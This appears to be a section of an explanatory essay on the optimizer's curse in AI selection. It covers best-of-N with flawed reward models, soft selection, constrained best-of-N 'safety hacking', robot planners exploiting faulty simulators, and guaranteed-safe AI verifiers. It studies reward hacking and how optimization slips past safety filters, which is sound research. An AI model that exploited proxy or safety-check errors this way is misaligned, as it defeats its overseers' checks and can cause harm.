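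There is a theoretical reason to expect that some intermediate setting will often work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed goal in a complex environment. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But the paper also proves that, however little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and degree of optimization beats the best policy chosen without information. It limits optimization with a KL penalty instead of a quantilizer. The proof shows that a suitable proxy exists, but it doesn't show that any particular proxy is suitable or identify the right degree of optimization.

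For some proxies, any amount of optimization does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which the average true reward is 0.31 before any optimization. One proxy overrates outputs that are bad but rare. Gradually optimizing for it raises the true reward to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. Another proxy has its largest error on an output that is already common, so both optimization and best-of-N selection lower the true reward from the start. A quantilizer has the same problem. If a worthless output makes up a fifth of the base distribution and has the highest proxy score, any quantilizer with a q of 20% or less will produce only that output.

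A designer who knows roughly how many options have badly wrong scores can do better. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can stay in any state, where a few states show a false reward. It proposes drawing at random from all states whose observed reward is at least 1 − √s, where s is the share of corrupt states. If 1% are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that the corrupt states show a reward of 1 and have a true reward of 0. About 9.9% of all states are sound and above the threshold, and their true reward averages 0.95. Including the corrupt 1% lowers the average to 0.86, while an agent that maximized observed reward would get almost nothing. If the designer wrongly thought only 0.01% of states were corrupt, the threshold would be 0.99 and the average would drop to about 0.5.

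## What happens when language models' answers are selected hard or softly?

To get better answers from a language model, a developer can use *best-of-N* selection, in which the model writes N answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. This is argmax over N options, so the optimizer's curse applies directly. The curse is also unusually easy to study here, because researchers can select harder by raising N and can often find the true value of the chosen answer, for example by checking the solution to a math problem.

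In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one reward model's scores as the true quality of answers and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they selected answers harder on the trained models' scores, those scores kept rising, but the first model's scores peaked and then fell.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reproduce this pattern in a toy example. An answer's score is its percentile u among all the answers the language model might write, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises to a maximum of 1 at the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The highest of N random percentiles has the density N·u^(N−1), which gives these averages:

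| N | Score of the chosen answer | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Judging by the scores, using 12 answers instead of 1,000 costs 0.08. It actually gains 0.65.

Accuracy still falls at high N with some newer reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested two small ones from 2025 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose and then fell as N increased to 512, and both models did worse than an older one of similar size. But in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), which went up to 8,192 answers, accuracy sometimes kept rising with the strongest reward model. All these reward models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results don't show how the largest ones behave at high N.

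### Stopping at the peak

If true value has a single peak as selection gets harder, a developer can look for it and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues say there is at most one turning point if selecting harder shifts probability steadily towards higher scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one always increases with the score. Best-of-N meets this condition, because going from N₁ to N₂ answers multiplies the density by (N₂/N₁)·u^(N₂−N₁), where u is the fraction of answers with lower scores. Their theorem is stated for any true value with upper and lower limits.

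That conclusion is too broad. Suppose answers that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1% are right, and all others are wrong. Best-of-N then returns a right answer 40% of the time with N = 1, 61% with N = 3, 5% with N = 45 and 63% with N = 1,000. True value rises, falls and rises again as N grows, so a developer who stopped at the first turning point would miss the later improvement. The conclusion does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the toy example, because averaging over the best-of-N density can't add changes of direction.

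Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, *HedgeTune*, finds a turning point from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. It converts the scores to percentiles and then solves for the N at which a small increase in N no longer changes the average true value v:

∫ v(u)(1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the toy example the solution is N = √156, or about 12.5, and 12 and 13 answers do equally well.

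The algorithm needs true values as well as proxy scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every answer. The sample may also have to be large. With N = 1,000, the chosen answer comes from the top 0.3% of answers 95% of the time. A sample of 1,000 checked answers contains only about three from that top 0.3%, so the estimate is least reliable when selection is hardest.

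HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-N. *Soft best-of-N* draws one of the N answers with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 5, three answers that score 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 have a 5%, 37% and 58% chance of being drawn. At the best λ, the true values and scores of the drawn answers are uncorrelated on average within each set of candidates. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, and Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning it was numerically harder.

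*Best-of-Poisson* generates a random number of answers, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This closely imitates the policy that maximizes average score minus a KL penalty, which is impractical to compute exactly for a language model. For the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher. But it is nearly optimal only for the proxy, so μ needs the same calibration as N.

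Khalaf and colleagues' first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model's scores served as the true values, and the proxy agreed with them except at the top, where it reversed the order. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ was about 10% more likely than ordinary best-of-N to choose an answer at least 10% better than a random one, from about N = 50 onwards. The proxy's error was mild, since even with unlimited N the answer it scored highest would have a higher true value than 95% of the others.

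The second experiment was more realistic and resembled the 2023 study. It used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, a reward model trained on human preferences as the judge, and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of the judge's comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the comparisons had the wrong label. As N grew, the selected answer's score from the judge was more likely to peak and then fall when the proxy had less data or more wrong labels. In some runs the score fell from the start, so picking an answer at random was best, and in others it dipped before rising. Well-tuned soft best-of-N reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-N and then stayed nearly level, so it helped only when N was larger than the best value for ordinary best-of-N.

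### Limiting selection however large N is

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection rule could do with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on *coverage*, which measures how likely the language model is to produce good answers. Let P(y) be the probability that the language model writes answer y, and P*(y) the probability that some better policy does. The coverage coefficient C is the average of P*(y)/P(y) over the better policy's answers. If the language model is right 5% of the time, and the better policy gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the language model does, C is 20.

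Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. As with a quantilizer that has q = 1/N, the average on the chosen answers can be at most N times as high, or Nε². Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret compared with the better policy is at most

C/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because the reward model has more chances to overrate a bad one. If values lie between 0 and 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, then N = 100 makes each term 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below about ε√C, here 0.03, and that in some cases no choice of N brings best-of-N close to that limit.

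Their own rule, *inference-time pessimism*, does reach it. It discards answers below a cutoff score, which depends on a setting β, and gives those above it a probability that rises linearly with the score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the rule draws from the top fifth, and the best answers are ten times as likely as under the language model. Sampling more answers doesn't raise that limit of ten, so more computing power doesn't mean harder selection. A 10% quantilizer has the same limit but makes every answer in its top tenth more likely by the same factor. The best β depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows.

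Best-of-N already comes close to the limit when the better policy doesn't need to make any single answer far more likely than C implies. This holds for questions with right and wrong answers, because the better policy can raise the probability of every right answer by the same factor.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N more broadly. They argue that when people can only compare answers, the natural measure is the *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. By this measure, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. A rare disastrous answer lowers the win rate less than it lowers an average score, because it counts as one loss however bad it is.

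Best-of-N still lowers the true win rate when N is too large, so Sriraman and Block derive a rule that avoids this. The rule samples N answers and picks one at random from the best-scoring 1/M of them, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With a perfect reward model, picking from the top tenth would win 95% of the time, so selecting harder could raise the win rate by at most 5 percentage points. M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using best-of-N unless they need protection against a large N.

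### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu and colleagues keep the argmax rule and correct the scores instead. Their method, *caution*, subtracts a penalty for answers unlike the ones the reward model can judge reliably. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, and its squared error becomes the penalty:

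corrected score = score − λ × prediction error.

Training the network requires questions and the language model's own answers to them, but nobody has to check whether those answers are right.

Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to generate the answers and trained the network only on GSM8K. They also tested it on harder math problems (MATH-500) and on reasoning tasks from a different field (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and, after the slash, at N = 512.

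| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the corrected score beats the plain one by about 10 points at N = 512. A developer who knew the best N could get about 8 of those points by using that N with the plain score. On the other two tasks, the penalty alone does better than the penalty combined with the reward model's scores, so adding those scores makes the choice worse.

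Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the correction dropped it to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer in the requested format rose from 976th to first. Preferring familiar answers works well on school math but could rule out an unusual answer that is better than the rest.

The network can also be too good at prediction. A larger one with about half the prediction error gave slightly lower accuracy at N = 512 (80.2% instead of 82.2%), apparently because it also predicted unusual answers well.

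Using several reward models also limits the damage from any one model's errors. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines soft selection with several reward models and calibrates each model's weight. This reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors on math and on questions about images without lowering performance. As with the leaderboard judges earlier, using several models helps less when their errors are correlated.

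### When softer selection helped and when it hurt

The three responses need different information about the reward model's errors.

| Response | What the developer needs to know | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier | True values for a sample with enough high-scoring answers | The best N differs between prompts, or there is more than one peak |
| Select softly | The average error on ordinary answers and the coverage, or a checked sample for tuning | The reward model is good, and the limit prevents useful selection |
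| Penalize uncertainty | Which answers the reward model is likely to misjudge | The reward model misjudges ordinary answers, or the best answers are unusual |

Huang and colleagues' experiments give the best evidence on what is lost by selecting answers softly. They tested best-of-8,192 against inference-time pessimism on GSM8K, harder math problems, and college math and chemistry questions. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, compared with picking an answer at random, when Mistral-7B wrote the answers.

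| Reward model, by number of parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −12% | +4% |
| 2 billion | +22% | +25% |
| 3 billion | +58% | +57% |
| About 8 billion | +64% | +53% |

The pattern is similar but weaker for the other language models and tasks. The softer rule was more accurate in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and in most cases where the softer rule was less accurate, the gap was under 4 percentage points.

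The comparison favors the softer rule because Huang and colleagues used the best β in each case but kept N at 8,192. They found that best-of-N performed about as well as the softer rule when N was well chosen. All three tasks have right and wrong answers, and based on their theory, they predict that the softer rule has little advantage over well-tuned best-of-N on such tasks. They expect a larger difference when graders also check the reasoning, as in a mathematical proof.

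They also looked at the scores for a single GSM8K question to see why hard selection can work so well. With the largest reward model, a right answer scored higher than every wrong one. Best-of-N would therefore always choose correctly on that question once N was large enough, while a softer rule could still return a wrong answer.

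## Does a safety check inside the same model protect the choice?

Stopping early and selecting softly limit how hard a system optimizes. Another approach lets it optimize freely, but only among options that have passed a safety check. The most ambitious version is *guaranteed-safe AI*, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that a plan meets the specification in that model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

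The proof covers everything that can happen in the model, but not what the model omits or gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for this in the guarantee. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 90%. But the model's error rate must stay within ε on the plan the system carries out. If developers measure ε on ordinary plans, a planner that searches through thousands may well pick one on which the model errs far more often.

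Suppose a company's model approves 1,000 routes for a delivery drone. Of these, 990 are safe. The other ten pass only because the model misjudges the wind between tall buildings, and the same mistake makes their predicted flight times less reliable. Both groups have the same average predicted time, but the standard deviation of the predicted times is one minute for the safe routes and three minutes for the unsafe ones.

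| How the company picks a route | Chance that the route is unsafe |
|---|---|
| At random from all approved routes | 1% |
| At random from the tenth with the shortest predicted times | 3.3% |
| The shortest predicted time | 78% |

Although 99% of the routes that pass the check are safe, the top-ranked one is usually unsafe. A quantilizer that picks at random from the fastest tenth of the approved routes limits the risk of choosing an unsafe one to ten times 1%, or 10%.

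Guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require choosing the best plan that passes. A company that checked routes in random order and flew the first one approved would face a risk of only 1%. The danger arises when something ranks the approved plans, or when the program that proposes them has learned which plans pass.

### Filtering a language model's answers

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes the same problem in language models. *Constrained best-of-N* adds a safety filter, which discards the answers it classifies as unsafe before the reward model ranks the rest. *Safety hacking* occurs when the chosen answer is unsafe despite passing the filter.

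Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as the number of candidates, N, grows if the scores of the unsafe answers that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail than those of the safe answers. A larger standard deviation is enough. In the simplest case, 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The chance of choosing one is then 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. With a better filter, the same failure takes more candidates. If such answers make up one in 10,000, the chance still reaches 95% with 30,000 candidates, even though the filter's average error is tiny.

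Their toy problem has three classes of answer.

| Class | Share of answers | True value | Standard deviation of the score's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and accepted | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe but accepted | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With one candidate, 2.3% of the accepted answers were unsafe. With 8,192, constrained best-of-N chose an unsafe answer 99.96% of the time, and the average true value fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept the unsafe share near 2.5% regardless of the number of candidates. With 8,192 candidates, the winning score averages about 2.6, so judging by the scores, choosing at random would lose about 1.8 in value, but it actually gains almost 0.6.

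This result depends on the unsafe answers having noisier scores. When Wachi and colleagues gave the unsafe answers the same error as the safe ones, best-of-N stopped choosing them by N = 32. The average true value of its choices rose to 0.8, slightly above the 0.785 from choosing at random. Ranking also has little chance to help in this toy problem, because all the safe answers are equally good.

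In the main experiments, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Llama Guard, a published safety model, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that remained. A separate classifier's labels were used as the ground truth for which answers were unsafe, so its mistakes affect all the figures. Wachi and colleagues then repeated the ranking with a different reward model, Skywork.

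| Reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | Of these, no safe answer had passed | Of these, an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Both rows use the same answers and the same filter, so the ranking alone explains the difference. Beaver gave some of the filter's mistakes very high scores, while Skywork tended to put them below safe answers. (With a different filter and Beaver, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%.)

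Wachi and colleagues also tested a milder rule, a version of inference-time pessimism applied after the filter. With Beaver, it was safer than best-of-N because it stayed closer to a random choice. With Skywork, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N, because milder selection lost part of the benefit of a good ranking.

They prove a limit for milder rules that doesn't depend on N. If a share κ of the accepted answers is unsafe, the chance of choosing one is at most

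κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)),

where C measures how strongly the rule concentrates on particular answers. For a draw from the top tenth, C is 10. Applied to the drone routes, this gives a limit of 31%, which is much looser than the quantilizer's own guarantee of 10%. Neither limit can fall below κ, because the filter's mistakes remain among the options.

### Robots that try each movement in a simulator

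*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a simulated robot arm. A published model, π0.5, controlled the arm by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. The test had 20 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without hitting an obstacle or a simulated human hand, each at three levels of difficulty. The robot attempted each of these 60 cases ten times.

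Every five control steps, π0.5 proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety, weighting the two equally, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest total. Khattar and colleagues then introduced errors into the simulator but left the robot's actual environment unchanged. In one version, the predicted positions of objects were typically off by 10 centimeters in each direction. In a second, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in a third it responded too strongly.

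With only one proposal, and so no selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. The table shows both percentages, in the same order, for selection from 75 proposals.

| Simulator used for scoring | Highest score | Soft selection at its best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8% / 4.5% | – |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% |
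| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% |

With the faulty simulators, taking the highest score raised safe completion to 47.0% and lowered violations to 9.1%, averaged over the three errors. That is about half of the accurate simulator's improvement in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

On some tasks, choosing from more proposals gave clearly worse results. On the most difficult tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The decline was similar when Khattar and colleagues increased the repetitions from 10 to 18. But they picked out these tasks after seeing the results, so the example shows that such a decline can happen, not how common it is.

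A safety score can fail to prevent an unsafe movement either because the movement earns enough points for progress to outweigh a predicted violation, or because the simulator misses the violation. To isolate the second kind of failure, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 40 of the cases, with errors in the object positions, and applied a stricter rule that discards every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe, then takes the remaining movement with the most progress. This rule picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it could choose from the first five proposals, and in 161 when it could choose from all 75.

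Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions in which none of the first five proposals passed the check. The rule made no choice in those decisions, so the study left them out of the count for five proposals. With 75 proposals, at least one always passed, so these presumably harder decisions could add only to the 161.

The number of missed violations also rose with more proposals under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A formal proof of safety in the same faulty simulator wouldn't have stopped these movements, because they were safe in that simulator.

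In any given decision, soft selection accepts a lower average score than taking the top movement, so the simulator predicts that it will do worse. But at the best settings, soft selection raised safe completion by more than 4 percentage points under both types of error in the arm's response and by 1.3 points under position errors.

Selecting too softly did reduce safe completion. Choosing at random from the 75 proposals is equivalent to having only one, and would have reduced safe completion by 4.9 and 4.0 points under the two arm errors and by 6.0 points with the accurate simulator. Under position errors the reduction would have been only 0.7 points, because the scores contained so little useful information.

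The gains from soft selection are probably somewhat exaggerated. Khattar and colleagues tested four degrees of softness on the same 60 cases, and the best one was different for each error. Each percentage has a standard error of up to 2 points, so picking the best of four could by itself inflate the measured gain by up to about 2 points.

Simulator errors may not fully explain the gains. With an arm that responded too weakly, soft selection completed the task safely in 53.0% of attempts, compared with 49.8% for hard selection with the accurate simulator. The scores cover only the next five steps, so they are an imperfect proxy even when the simulation is accurate, and softer selection might have helped there too. Both the robot and the errors were artificial, and the errors in a real robot's world model could be rarer, larger or more concentrated in particular situations.

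### Margins, uncertainty and second checks

One way to protect the choice is to add a safety margin. Suppose the drone must stay 5 meters away from people, and the model's predicted distances have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. Of 1,000 routes that actually come 4 meters from someone, about 23 would appear safe. If the company requires a predicted distance of 6 meters, probably none of the 1,000 would appear safe enough, but about 32 of a million would. The margin therefore has to grow with the number of routes the planner searches, and a wider margin rejects more safe routes. It also gives little protection against something missing from the model, such as a new crane.

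Developers can also limit how far ahead the system plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares a true and an approximate world model whose probabilities for the next step differ by at most δ, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. It then looks for pairs of policies that the two models rank in opposite order, each by a margin of more than ε. No such pair exists if the planning horizon is at most

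[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2 steps.

With an ε of 1 and a δ of 1%, the limit is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a δ of 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The paper also proves that if the two models don't rank all policies identically, they rank at least one pair in opposite orders, even among nearly optimal policies. The reversal can be tiny, so this result is less alarming than the title suggests.

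A third repair is a world model that represents its own uncertainty. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose judging each plan by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% given the evidence, and under them a plan's risk of harm is 0.1%, 2% and 60%. The weighted average is about 0.9%, so a check with a limit of 1% would approve the plan. If a theory with a probability of 1% counts as plausible, the pessimistic rule uses the 60% risk and rejects the plan.

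Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the pessimistic estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every step. Because this guarantee covers all plans at once, searching for the best one can't undermine it. But the guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered, and a strong guarantee requires the estimate to take very unlikely theories into account.

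Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a game with ten slot machines that explode if they pay out too much. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee would mean considering theories with as little as 0.005% of the total probability. At the most cautious settings, the rule rejected almost every action and earned little. At moderate settings, it did about as well as using the weighted average. For realistic world models, a neural network would have to approximate these probabilities, and the researchers list preventing an agent from finding loopholes in the network's risk estimates as an open problem.

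The remaining proposals add checks that don't rely on the planner's model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs the Safeguarded AI program, which originally sought agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the program's May 2026 statement of aims, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely now. The program's first applications are in cybersecurity.

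Formal proof works better for software than for drones, because a mathematical model of a program can be nearly exact. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) argues that a small, trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Such a checker removes errors in the check but not in the model or the specification, so Ammann wants people to audit the specifications and assumptions carefully.

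Dalrymple and Ammann both also recommend comparing the model's predictions with what happens and keeping a backup controller ready to take over. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the model's error during operation and adjusting the safety estimate to match. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, describe a system that can switch from planning with its model to following a learned policy directly. A search inside the model can't distort real observations, but these observations help only if they reveal the error before it does harm.

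A second check before takeoff could catch some errors, provided it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. If the drone company's second check made the same error about the wind between buildings, it would pass the same ten unsafe routes, and the fastest route would still be unsafe 78% of the time. If the second check instead used records of real flights and caught each unsafe route with a probability of 90%, the chance that the fastest remaining route is unsafe would fall to 13%. For a route picked at random from the fastest tenth, the chance would fall from 3.3% to 0.3%.
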